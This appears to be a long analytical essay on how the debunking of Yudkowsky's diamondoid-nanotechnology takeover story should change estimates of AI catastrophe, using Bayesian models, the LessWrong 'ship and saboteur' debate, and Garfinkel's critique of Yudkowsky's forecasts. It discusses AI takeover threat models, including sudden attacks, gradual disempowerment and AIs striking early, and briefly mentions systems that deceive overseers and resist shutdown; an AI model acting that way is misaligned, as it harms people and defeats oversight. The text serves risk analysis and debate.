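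The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected to the whole design of RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It asked why a future AI should limit itself to three methods that RAND had thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to do whatever else it wanted, including killing the survivors.

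The Observatory is right that taking control is easier than killing everyone directly, and that control is dangerous enough. Its example is weaker, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. One reader of the reply said it should have started by describing a strategy that an AI could use. The Observatory had already conceded that calculations would do little to prove or disprove its kind of scenario, and that much depends on whether a person finds it plausible. Readers who aren't satisfied with that will keep asking for concrete examples, which is how showcase scenarios arise.

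### Sudden death and slower defeat

RAND's four requirements help explain why nanotechnology was so useful to Yudkowsky's story. If it is easy to develop, it meets all of them except the wish to kill us. His bacteria would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air, giving the AI a way to affect the whole physical world. They would need only a little unwitting human help, so the AI would have little to hide. The same technology could provide the AI with everything it needed once the humans were dead.

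A disease that killed everyone would also kill the people who run the power stations. The Sociable reports that RAND researchers expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down if a pandemic killed enough people. To keep running afterward, an AI would need some replacement for human industry before it attacked.

One kind of catastrophe, in which an AI that needs no human industry kills everyone without warning, therefore depends on nanotechnology being easy. If nanotechnology is hard, an AI has a reason to keep people alive until machines can run mines, factories and power stations without them. Robots might eventually do this, but it would take enormous numbers of them, and people would probably notice them being built. A sudden attack would still be possible if the AI didn't care about its own survival, or if it kept a few people alive to maintain it, but the scenario would then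 need an extra assumption.

So the failure may change which catastrophe we should expect as well as how likely catastrophe is. Suppose a person gives an 8% chance to sudden death through nanotechnology and a 12% chance to slower kinds of AI catastrophe, for a total of 20%. She then becomes convinced that nanotechnology won't be available. Some of the AIs that would have used it would presumably try something slower instead. Let f be the fraction of those cases in which the slower attempt would succeed:

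new total = slower + (f × sudden)

If f is 50%, the new total is 12% + 4% = 16%. Her credence in catastrophe has fallen from 20% to 16%, but her credence in a slow one has risen from 12% to 16%. If f is zero, the total falls to 12%, and if f is 100%, it stays at 20%. Kokotajlo seems to favour a high value, since he expects that superintelligences would find better ways of taking over if nanotechnology took them ten years. titotal would presumably choose a lower one, because a slower plan gives people more time to discover and stop it. This calculation covers only the loss of the route. If the route's failure also suggests that the world is restrictive, the 12% should come down too.

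A slower catastrophe needn't look like an attack. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments gradually hand over work to AIs until the AIs make all the decisions. This requires neither secrecy nor unknown chemistry. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process that ends in permanent disempowerment, in which people remain alive and perhaps prosperous but can never regain control of their future. They stress that people can hand over decisions without this result as long as they keep a realistic way to take them back.

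These slower routes would give people more warning, but the warning might not save them, because people have often seen a danger coming and done very little about it. The people in Sotala's story know that letting AIs run things is risky. They carry on because they have built so much around the AIs, which are profitable and provide things they like.

An AI could also cause a catastrophe without taking over the world. Sotala imagines several AIs that each worry about a rival acting first. They attack early, even though they expect to fail, because they think waiting would make their chances worse. People contain them, but only after they have done terrible damage. Sotala calls the power to cause a catastrophe of this kind, with ten million deaths or more, a "major strategic advantage", to distinguish it from the power to dominate the world. Without nanotechnology, it would be harder for an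 AI to win with a single secret attack, so failed attacks, which would clearly warn the survivors, might make up more of the remaining danger.

People who give a single number for "doom" may be thinking of very different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls the word a catch-all for people using AI to make weapons, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AIs that rapidly improve other AIs. Axios reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Extinction is a narrower outcome than things going really badly, so these aren't two estimates of the same risk. Someone who expected nanotechnology to kill everyone overnight has much more reason to change their number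 because of titotal's findings than someone mainly worried about terrorists with AI tools, who has almost none.

The change also affects what people should do about the danger. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one scenario can make another worse. Governments that fear a sudden disaster might let only a few trusted organisations use the most powerful AI. That could make an accident or an attack less likely, but it would also concentrate power, which the essay treats as a separate danger that might call for wider access. Someone who now considers a slow loss of control more likely than a sudden strike has less reason to accept that trade-off, and more reason to care about who controls the most powerful systems and whether anyone else could take that control away.

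## Why the example was offered and how it was chosen

Removing one route from a long list barely weakens the capability argument if all the routes are about equally promising. But Yudkowsky deliberately chose his example, told it for years and used it to persuade people. How much its failure should weaken the argument therefore depends on what he was using it for and why he preferred it to other stories. Readers of titotal's post debated this on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, mostly using the example of a ship.

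### The ship, the boilers and the saboteur

The argument began when a commenter wrote that replicators that kill everything don't require diamondoid technology, because highly engineered bacteria would be enough. A critic noticed that the method had changed but the conclusion had not. The critic thought that people who replace the mechanism behind a claim because the old one turned out not to work should lower their confidence in the claim "at least somewhat", especially if they had proposed the old mechanism many times.

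In the critic's illustration, Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on thermodynamics and steel, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will still sink because it will hit a sandbar. The critic granted that she could be right, but thought her listeners should notice the switch and worry a little less, especially if she founded a group that talks about why the ship will sink.

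One reader objected that the original theory was sabotage. An exploding boiler was one possible answer when people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, but it was never the reason for expecting the ship to sink. The critic didn't see how this changed anything. If someone warns about a lone saboteur and says "By exploding the boiler" whenever people ask how he would do it, learning that he couldn't explode the boiler is still some evidence that he isn't dangerous.

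A defender of Yudkowsky then rewrote the story as a close parody of *AGI Ruin*. The saboteur became MacGyver, the television hero who escapes trouble by improvising gadgets from whatever is lying around. Alice publishes 43 points about how MacGyver will sink the ship. In the second, he gets to the boilers, reverses the polarity of the induction coils and overloads the thermostat, and the boilers explode. She offers this as her usual concrete example and as a lower bound on what he could do. Bob, in a parody of titotal, replies at length that a saboteur could distract one guard with a clanging sound but would still have to deal with the other, and would spend much of his time working out what went wrong with the last explosion. He says only that the results might be less spectacular than Alice expects when he discusses MacGyver in particular.

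The defender thought Bob had made exploding boilers less likely but hadn't measurably changed the chance that the ship would sink. The boilers weren't "load-bearing", meaning the conclusion would stand without them. If the defender gave "MacGyver Ruin" a 56.4% chance before reading Bob, they still gave it 56.4% afterwards.

The critic replied by imagining that the people who fear MacGyver confer, pick the ten clearest ways he could destroy the ship, and learn that none of them works. The critic found it hard to believe that this shouldn't lower anyone's credence at all. If ten failures should lower it, one presumably should too, by a smaller amount. The critic also imagined a world in which believers had never given an example and had always said that MacGyver's skill at improvising was reason enough to worry. The critic thought that most people would worry less in that world, and that refuting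 an example should make us worry less too, because it moves us closer to that world.

In their last reply, the defender said that nobody could measure such a small change in a guess, not even the person who made it. Without a detailed model that people trusted, a change would have to be at least 0.1 percentage points, and possibly more, to be noticeable. The defender asked how much the critic meant by "some" and "somewhat".

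By Bayes' rule, a credence of 56.4% falls by less than 0.1 points only if the likelihood ratio is above about 0.996. So the defender has to believe that the boilers are almost exactly as likely to fail inspection if MacGyver is deadly as if he is harmless. Somebody could believe that, but it is a strong claim, and being vague about your own credence doesn't support it. If you can't measure your credence, you might miss a fall of three points as easily as a fall of a twentieth of a point.

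The inference from ten examples to one also works in a simple model. The numbers here and in the rest of the section are illustrative. Suppose a deadly MacGyver has exactly one working plan. Each of the ten listed plans has a 5% chance of being it, which leaves a 50% chance that it is a plan nobody has thought of. A harmless MacGyver has no working plan. If one listed plan fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, and the defender's credence that MacGyver is deadly falls from 56.4% to 55.1%. If all ten fail, the ratio is 0.5 and the credence falls from 56.4% to 39.3%. One failure is therefore some evidence against a deadly MacGyver, as the critic says, though it can be weak evidence, as the defender says.

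The comparison with an imaginary world without examples is less convincing. It shows that a refuted example should lose whatever credence it had earned, but some people had never given it any. Refuting an example also doesn't quite return us to that world. If believers have never offered an example, they may have a good one that they haven't bothered to give. After a refutation, we know that the one they chose was bad, which could leave their case weaker than if they had said nothing.

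### Proof, answer or illustration

The critic and the defender had different uses of an example in mind. Someone might offer an example to prove the general claim by giving a lower bound, to answer people who ask "how?", or just to make the claim easier to picture.

A lower bound has the most to lose. If a climber says that a mountain is climbable because she knows a path to the top, her path proves her claim, provided that it exists. Let T be the capability argument and E the claim that a superintelligence could build and use the machines in Yudkowsky's story. If E is true then T is true, so:

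P(T) = P(E) + P(T | not-E) × P(not-E)

Suppose a reader has 50% credence in E, and would have 40% credence in T if E were false. Her credence in T is 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 70%. If she learns that E is false, it drops to 40%. She keeps her other reasons for believing T, but much of her confidence depended on the story.

Some listeners doubt that a computer program could hurt them because they can't think of a way it could. A scenario offered in answer to "how?" usually only removes that objection, and if the scenario fails, the objection returns. A listener who had raised her probability of AI catastrophe from 30% to 40% because of the scenario should go back to about 30%, or lower if the failure makes her doubt that anyone has a better answer. A listener who never had the objection has little reason to change her estimate.

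A vivid example can fail without weakening the argument it illustrates. If a teacher explains compound interest with an imaginary bank account and a pupil objects that no bank pays that rate, the objection doesn't matter, because the pupil can still check the arithmetic.

Yudkowsky says that in 2022 he was using the diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound. The defender's parody keeps this feature. In it, Alice says that her lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point, and the defender then calls the boilers "just a concrete example". This makes the defence harder, because an author who says that an example is sufficient to carry the point is relying on it to some extent.

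He used the story differently elsewhere. In the version from about 2013, which he called a "concrete illustration", the superintelligence looks for the fastest route to more power in the real world. He said it doesn't matter what comes after molecular nanotechnology, because anything more advanced would be overkill from a human point of view. In the question session of his TED talk, he wondered aloud whether an AI could build its own synthetic biology, or go straight past that to covalently bonded equivalents. This looks like an answer to "how?", though he still offered the research as support, adding that people had done advanced design work on this sort of thing.

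The layout of Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives the defender some support. In the preamble, he explains that people have different ideas about why they would survive AGI, and each wants a different point answered first. He had failed several times to organise his reasons well, so he settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants". In the edition MIRI hosts, he tells readers who know the basics that they can skip to Section B, which covers the technical difficulties of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). The nanotechnology story comes before Section B, so he evidently thought that readers who already knew the argument could do without it.

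Yudkowsky still had to convince the people who couldn't skip the basics that an AI could win. The story may have been most of their reason for believing it. One commenter under titotal's post said that Yudkowsky often denies that his argument depends on nanotechnology, and thought he was obviously right. That may be true of Yudkowsky's own reasons, but a newcomer who was persuaded by the story has different reasons and should lower their confidence more if the story is refuted.

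### Conservation of expected evidence

People can work out how much an example counted as evidence for them by asking what they would have concluded if it had held up. The rule that kept the cyclist's estimates of her slow puncture consistent applies here too. Yudkowsky described it in a 2007 essay and called it conservation of expected evidence. One of his illustrations came from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who wrote against the witch trials. Accusers took a woman's bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. This broke the rule, because a fact and its opposite can't both be evidence for the same claim.

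Let S be the claim that the scenario holds up under scrutiny. The rule is:

P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) + P(not-S) × P(T | not-S)

Suppose a reader has 50% credence in the capability argument. She thinks the scenario has a 70% chance of holding up, and knows that she would become 60% confident in the argument if it did. Her credence after a refutation is then fixed:

0.50 = (0.7 × 0.60) + (0.3 × P(T | not-S))
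P(T | not-S) = (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.3 = 26.7%

She stood to gain 10 points and has lost more than 23. The loss is larger because she expected the scenario to survive, so its failure was the more surprising result. In general:

fall = rise × P(S) / P(not-S)

If she had given the scenario only a 10% chance of holding up, and its holding up would still have raised her estimate by 10 points, then its failure should lower her estimate by about 1 point, to 48.9%. If its holding up wouldn't have changed her estimate, its failure shouldn't change it either, however likely she thought each result was.

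So a person can consistently ignore the refutation if they strongly expected it, or if they would also have ignored evidence that diamondoid bacteria were feasible. Both are easy to claim in hindsight, so it helps to remember how you treated the story before 2023. If you used to repeat it to doubters because physicists had worked out the details, you probably cared whether those details were right.

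The defender of MacGyver's reputation was careful to say that Bob's reply made exploding boilers a little less likely, and that an equally guarded reply in the other direction would have made them a little more likely. But the defender didn't say whether good news about the boilers would have raised the 56.4%. If it would have, Bob's reply has to lower that figure.

In a separate debate about how soon powerful AI will arrive, someone fairly complained that people kept telling them to expect it sooner after each new advance, without knowing what they had expected. They might have already accounted for the advance in their forecast. For the same reason, nobody can tell a stranger how much to change their mind after reading titotal's post. But someone who already expected diamondoid bacteria to fail couldn't also have been relying on them as a lower bound.

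The calculation also treats the refutation as certain, but titotal didn't prove that the machines are impossible. Suppose the reader who began at 50% still gives the scenario a 10% chance of holding up after reading the post. She should mix her two possible conclusions in that proportion:

(0.1 × 60%) + (0.9 × 26.7%) = 30%

Her credence falls by 20 points instead of 23. A reader who finds titotal less convincing should lower their credence by less, and one who now thinks the scenario more likely should raise it.

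### Losing the strongest example

An advocate who has time for only one example will usually choose the best one available. This makes its loss more expensive than the loss of a typical route. Suppose there are five independent routes, one with a 60% chance of working and four with a 20% chance each. By the formula for several routes, the chance that at least one works is:

All five: 1 − (0.4 × 0.8^4) = 83.6%
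Without the strongest: 1 − 0.8^4 = 59.0%
Without one of the weak ones: 1 − (0.4 × 0.8^3) = 79.5%

Removing the strongest route lowers the total by about 25 percentage points, and removing a weak one lowers it by about 4. If the advocate had picked an example at random from the five, the total after removing it would average 75.4%. If we thought the example had a 50% chance of being the strongest route and was otherwise a weak one, we should expect a total of about 69%.

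Yudkowsky seems to have chosen the diamondoid story for its strength as an example, since he presented it as the fastest route to power that a superintelligence would find and kept using it for many years.

But a commenter who didn't share his enthusiasm thought his interest in nanotechnology came mostly from what he had read when he was "young and impressionable". The commenter believed that neither of them considered nanotechnology necessary for a catastrophe, and expected practical obstacles to push an AI towards simpler methods that work, such as conventional biotechnology. On this account, the story was just the example that came most easily to mind, so refuting it should weaken the case for catastrophe less. Both accounts could be partly true, since the ideas people meet when they are young often keep seeming the strongest.

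The "strongest" route here is the one most likely to work, however impressive its weapon, because the 60% in the calculation is the chance that a route would work. Yudkowsky never said that nanotechnology was the best weapon a superintelligence could have. But someone choosing a lower bound should choose the route they are surest of, so calling the story a lower bound makes it more likely that he was giving up his strongest route.

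His defenders can reply that the list omits the most important route, one that no human has thought of. Suppose we add such a route and give it a 70% chance of working. The total probability rises to 95.1%, and removing the strongest known route lowers it only to 87.7%. If you are very confident in unknown routes, no known route can matter much. But nobody can get that 70% by examining the route, because nobody knows what it is. The estimate has to rest on a general belief about how much intelligence can achieve, which the example was supposed to help establish.

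### Faint praise

If someone's best example fails, that is also evidence about the examples they didn't give. Suppose a teacher's university reference for a student says only that he is polite and punctual. The reader will probably have a lower opinion of the student's academic ability after reading it. In 2013, the psychologists Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn published a Bayesian model of this effect, known as damning with faint praise. A teacher who wants to help would normally mention the student's greatest strengths, so the reader takes silence about his ability as evidence that there was nothing good to say.

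The inference works only if the teacher would have known about the student's ability and would have been willing to mention it. A simplified version of the model applies the same conditions to takeover stories. Let G be the claim that a good example exists, meaning a route that a human could describe and that would survive expert scrutiny. Let k be the chance that the advocate would know of it if it existed, and d the chance that an advocate who knew of it would say so. If G is true, the chance that we hear only a weak example is:

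P(weak example | G) = 1 − (k × d)

If G is false, people can only offer weak examples, so the probability of a weak example is 100%. Suppose we start with 50% credence in G. If k is 80% and d is 90%, the likelihood ratio is 0.28 and our credence falls to about 22%.

This doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would win, because it might find a route that no human could describe. Suppose the capability argument has a 90% chance of being true if a good human example exists and a 50% chance if none does. Someone who is 50% confident in G is then 70% confident in the capability argument, and the weak example affects both beliefs:

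| What we assume about the advocate | Credence that a good example exists | Credence in the capability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing any example | 50% | 70% |
| Would probably know and say so (k = 80%, d = 90%) | 22% | 59% |
| Probably wouldn't know (k = 10%, d = 90%) | 48% | 69% |
| Would know but probably wouldn't say (k = 80%, d = 20%) | 46% | 68% |

Kokotajlo's defence belongs in the row where the advocate probably wouldn't know. If Yudkowsky was an amateur making a first guess, his failure to produce a good example is only weak evidence that none exists. But by 2022 he had been telling the story for sixteen years, and had spent much of that time among people who thought about the same danger. That should raise k somewhat, although it wouldn't make him an expert.

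Yudkowsky also named other routes in the 2022 essay, more than a year before titotal's post. That makes him less like the teacher who could think of nothing except punctuality, and less like Alice, whose sandbar looks suspicious because she brings it up only after Bob has dealt with the boilers. But he worked out the alternatives in much less detail, so critics had less to examine.

An advocate may also withhold a better example because publishing it would be dangerous. In the comments on titotal's post, one person said that explaining exactly which kind of engineered bacteria could be dangerous would be a serious "infohazard", meaning information that could do harm if it spread. Another replied that they knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria before they did harm, but couldn't reveal it because that was an infohazard too.

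The joke is fair, since anyone can claim to have a secret argument, but so is the worry about publishing. A plan that criminals could carry out today is a worse example to publish than one that depends on machines nobody can build. This would be a respectable reason to keep talking about nanotechnology while believing that something else was more likely, but it isn't the reason Yudkowsky gives in *AGI Ruin*.

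Another commenter pointed out that if believers keep their best arguments private, sceptics can't engage with them, and the people who remain in the field will tend to be those readier to believe and defer. The commenter suggested that both sides choose a sceptic they both trust who has the relevant expertise, and let that person examine the arguments privately, perhaps under a contract not to share them. The sceptic could then tell everyone else whether the private examples were any better than the public one, without describing them.

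## What the error says about its author

Most people can't check these arguments themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Many believe Yudkowsky, who has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else. If he was wrong about diamondoid bacteria, his other judgements may deserve less trust, including his judgement that a superintelligence would beat us. His error could therefore lower a reader's confidence in the capability argument, even if the chemistry of diamond has no bearing on it.

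### When the speaker matters

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is often a fallacy. Suppose a man convicted of drink-driving argues for lower speed limits and cites official crash figures. Anyone can look up the figures, so his conviction is no reason to doubt them. But if he testifies that a traffic light was red, the court can reasonably ask how much he had drunk that evening, because it has only his word for it.

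Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional accounts of argument leave out the speaker's reliability, although it seems to affect how strong an argument is. Bayes' rule can include it. A person's source reliability is the probability that what they assert on a subject tracks the truth. It depends on their knowledge and honesty, and it varies by subject, so someone can be reliable on AI but unreliable on chemistry. The diamondoid story raises doubts only about Yudkowsky's knowledge.

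The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of this in 2003. In one version, a reliable source asserts a claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable source asserts it with some fixed probability, true or not. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable and a the probability that an unreliable source would assert the claim. Then:

likelihood ratio of the assertion = [r + (1 − r) × a] / [(1 − r) × a]

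Suppose a reader has 20% credence in a claim, and then an author whom she considers 70% likely to be reliable asserts it. An unreliable author would assert it half the time. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the later calculations unless they come with somebody's name.)

P(asserts | true) = 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85
P(asserts | false) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The ratio is about 5.67, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 1.42 and her credence to 58.6%.

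She then learns that the author has made a technical error on a related subject. Reliable authors make such errors 15% of the time and unreliable ones 35% of the time. The odds that he is reliable were 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.15 / 0.35 brings them down to 1, or a probability of 50%. With r at 50%, the likelihood ratio of his assertion is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and her credence in the claim is 42.9%. Her credence has fallen by about 16 points, though she has learned nothing new about the claim itself.

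A second reader may have worked through the argument herself and reached 58.6% without giving the author's opinion any weight. If she didn't rely on the mistaken step, she should stay at 58.6%. Lowering her estimate because the author made a mistake elsewhere would be the fallacy that logic textbooks warn about.

Few readers of *AGI Ruin* are entirely like either of these two. Someone might follow the reasoning about chess herself but take Yudkowsky's word that cautious analysis had established what nanotechnology could do. She should discount only the part she took on trust. That part may be large, because nobody can check by reasoning alone how much a superintelligence could do in a laboratory, and people who feel sure about it may have got their confidence from him.

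In Bovens and Hartmann's model, making an unlikely claim also makes a person seem less reliable. When the first reader hears the author assert something she thought only 20% likely, she should lower her estimate of his reliability from 70% to 48%, before she hears about the error. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model on volunteers and found that people initially rate a source as less reliable when he vouches for an unlikely hypothesis. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studies the same two-way influence.

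This is reasonable, but it makes sceptics hard to persuade. A reader who starts with 1% credence in AI catastrophe and hears a warning from someone she considered 70% likely to be reliable should lower that estimate to about 4%. Her credence in catastrophe still rises, but only to about 5%.

The model also assumes that unreliable people assert claims more or less at random, but some have a consistent bias, and the most common complaint about Yudkowsky is that he is too fond of dramatic predictions. If an unreliable author would announce a catastrophe 90% of the time whether or not one was coming, the assertion raises the reader's credence from 20% to only 47% before the error and 35% after it. In a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, a source can even be wrong more often than chance, in which case an assertion is evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky's record isn't nearly bad enough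 for his assertions to count that way. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn compared the two models in large-scale computer simulations in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020).

### The forecasts that went wrong

In June 2022, the month *AGI Ruin* appeared, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which lists Yudkowsky's less successful predictions. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject.

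The oldest example is about nanotechnology. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought Drexler was giving a date around 2013. He considered it virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse the technology, which would be powerful enough to destroy the planet, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. As part of his evidence, he said that atomic force probes could already put single atoms anywhere we liked. Moriarty's team later had great trouble doing anything like this on diamond.

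By 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute announced a new programming language called Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel hadn't evaluated the technical work from this period, but he knew of nothing promising built on it.

Garfinkel's next example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who find deep insights and write an AI that can improve its own code. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter much more. The AI systems of the following years needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better, although he had also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky's forecast also included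 nanotechnology. When Hanson asked about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right except for the tail end, after the AI gets nanotechnology.

Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had treated some early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps. This charge is harder to assess because it depends on how good one thinks the arguments were. After commenters suggested a more favourable reading, Garfinkel said he might drop one of his examples, which concerned arguments from the mathematics of rational choice.

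### The forecasts that went right

Yudkowsky's best-known success is his forecast that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, which critics had doubted. The forecast looks good because AlphaFold 2, a much weaker program, has since solved most of the problem.

But AlphaFold 2 solved a somewhat different problem from the one in Yudkowsky's takeover story. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, whereas the AI in the story designs a protein to do a particular job. A commenter pointed out that AlphaFold 2 also uses comparisons with a protein's evolutionary relatives in other species, which a newly invented protein wouldn't have. Yudkowsky agreed that it hadn't solved the full problem, and said this was why we don't yet have general nanotechnology made from proteins. However, Sosnick et al. (2023) list protein design among AlphaFold's uses, so the program has also helped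 with the harder problem.

A separate criticism is that he was right for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky argued that folding had to be solvable because evolution had kept finding proteins that fold. According to *A critique of Yudkowsky’s protein folding heuristic*, evolution's success doesn't show that folding is easy in general. Evolution had billions of years, and kept only the proteins that happened to fold well. AlphaFold learned from this small and unusually orderly set, with the help of structures that people had already measured. (Biologists had started on that work in the early 1950s, when, as McDonough (2024), in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*, recounts, two of them set out to model a protein taken from sperm whale meat.)

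The critique goes too far in claiming that such a program is guaranteed to fail on anything outside that set. But its main point does make the forecast weaker evidence about nanotechnology, because nature contains no similar collection of working diamondoid machines. Yudkowsky deserves more credit for the forecast than for the general rule he drew from it.

His other success is a bet with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. In November 2021 the two discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

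Their predictions differed slightly. Yudkowsky spoke of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano had said he would concede if a company made a credible public claim to a gold under contest conditions, in a comment on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

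Christiano had agreed beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". A bit is a factor of two, which is the likelihood ratio between the probabilities Yudkowsky and Christiano had given the result (0.16 / 0.08). If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. An observer who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. But when a reader objected that this was far too strong, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

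Both men had given a gold medal less than an even chance. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his hunch about a field he had never worked in, and thought it revealed little about their deeper disagreements. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of progress, because five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far beyond anything an AI had managed. Yudkowsky won fairly, but the bet was about mathematics, where both sides of the argument over nanotechnology expect AI to do well.

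### How much the record should count

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. The choice of examples makes a large difference to the calculation. Suppose, as before, that reliable people go wrong on 15% of a certain kind of prediction and unreliable people on 35%. If someone searches twenty predictions for a mistake, the chance of finding at least one is:

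Reliable: 1 − 0.85^20 = 96.1%
Unreliable: 1 − 0.65^20 = 99.98%

Critics can find an embarrassing forecast by nearly anyone who has published predictions for twenty years. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, so it should lower a 70% estimate of a forecaster's reliability only to 69%. The diamondoid story is better evidence, because Yudkowsky picked it himself as something he was sure of.

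In his reflections on the discussion, Garfinkel accepted that he hadn't done enough in his post to support its main claim. He had set Yudkowsky's long experience against Yudkowsky's mistakes without really exploring how to weigh them. He said that a few years earlier he had read old essays and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away with the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. For the post, he used the examples that immediately came to mind.

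Garfinkel still thought the 1999 forecast was important. Some commenters had compared it to a silly school essay that nobody should hold against an adult. He replied that it was very unusual for someone that young to conclude that a new technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and to found an organisation because of it. The forecast also closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now predicting about AI.

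Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed with the post. He ranked Yudkowsky among the world's leading thinkers on an extremely hard subject. He argued that most people have a cleaner record only because they never made big claims, and called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He accepted that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and then give the corrected views significant weight. He also suspected that Yudkowsky reports the conclusions of his own reasoning, while more cautious people report estimates that already include other people's opinions. If so, Yudkowsky will look worse calibrated even if his reasoning is just as good.

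Garfinkel answered that original thinking and assigning probabilities well are different skills. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the theory, or may have believed it early because he believes things too readily. Garfinkel still thought that pioneers' views usually deserve some extra weight, but that a poor enough record could cancel it.

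Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who took Garfinkel's side on this point, showed why the exact probability can matter. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that probability, work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI ends humanity in all the others. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which would reduce the value of the same work by less than half. Ngo thought that people should divide their effort among a few coherent views of the world instead of averaging probabilities, and that the division wouldn't depend much on how confident each view's author was. Shah disagreed, because moving a view's share from 10% to 20% doubles the money and time people spend on it.

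Both sides have a point, but the diamondoid mistake bears only on Yudkowsky's judgement of probabilities. His originality is still a good reason to consider the capability argument. But someone whose credence in the argument is 95% instead of 60% because he sounded so sure is relying on that judgement, where his record is weaker. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, and still called that extremely high.

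### Whether other believers reached the conclusion independently

Many people besides Yudkowsky take the danger seriously, and most of them don't rely on diamondoid bacteria. If they reached their conclusion independently, his error should matter less. Suppose a second person, also 70% likely to be reliable, asserts the same claim. The effect depends on whether she worked it out herself or is only repeating what the first person said:

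| The second person | Credence before the first person's error | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the claim independently | 88.9% | 81.0% |
| Had a 50% chance of simply repeating the first | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| Simply repeated the first | 58.6% | 42.9% |

Unlike a person who only repeats the claim, an independent witness raises the reader's credence and limits how far it falls if the first person turns out to be wrong. The middle row is probably closest to the debate about AI, since people in the same community read the same essays and influence each other even when they think for themselves.

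Garfinkel named Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising these worries. He was concerned that new members of the community were deferring to them directly or through "deference cascades", in which people adopt a view from others who adopted it from someone else. His main evidence was the reaction to *Death with Dignity*, an essay from earlier in 2022 in which Yudkowsky treated human extinction as almost certain. Garfinkel thought the essay contained no significant new arguments but still alarmed many readers, and he doubted that anyone else could have had that effect by writing the same thing.

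Learning an argument from someone doesn't prevent you from checking it. Mathematicians are taught Pythagoras's theorem, and their agreement is still good evidence because each of them can follow the proof. We can judge how independent a believer is by asking whether they would have noticed if the argument were wrong. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funds work on AI risk, is a fairly good witness because he publicly dismissed the danger at first, later changed his mind, and wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. People who were alarmed from the first essay they read are weaker witnesses.

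Even careful believers may not be a fair sample. Garfinkel points out that people who find the argument convincing are more likely to spend years studying it, so a poll of those who have studied it may overestimate the risk. The effect also works in the other direction, because people who dismiss an argument at first glance rarely test it thoroughly.

Researchers also agree less about the details than about the general danger. Many worry about AI but reject Yudkowsky's expectation of a very sudden jump in ability, and Garfinkel reports that many had moved away from that idea since entering the field. Their views are therefore better evidence that AI could be dangerous than that a superintelligence could build whatever it needed within days.

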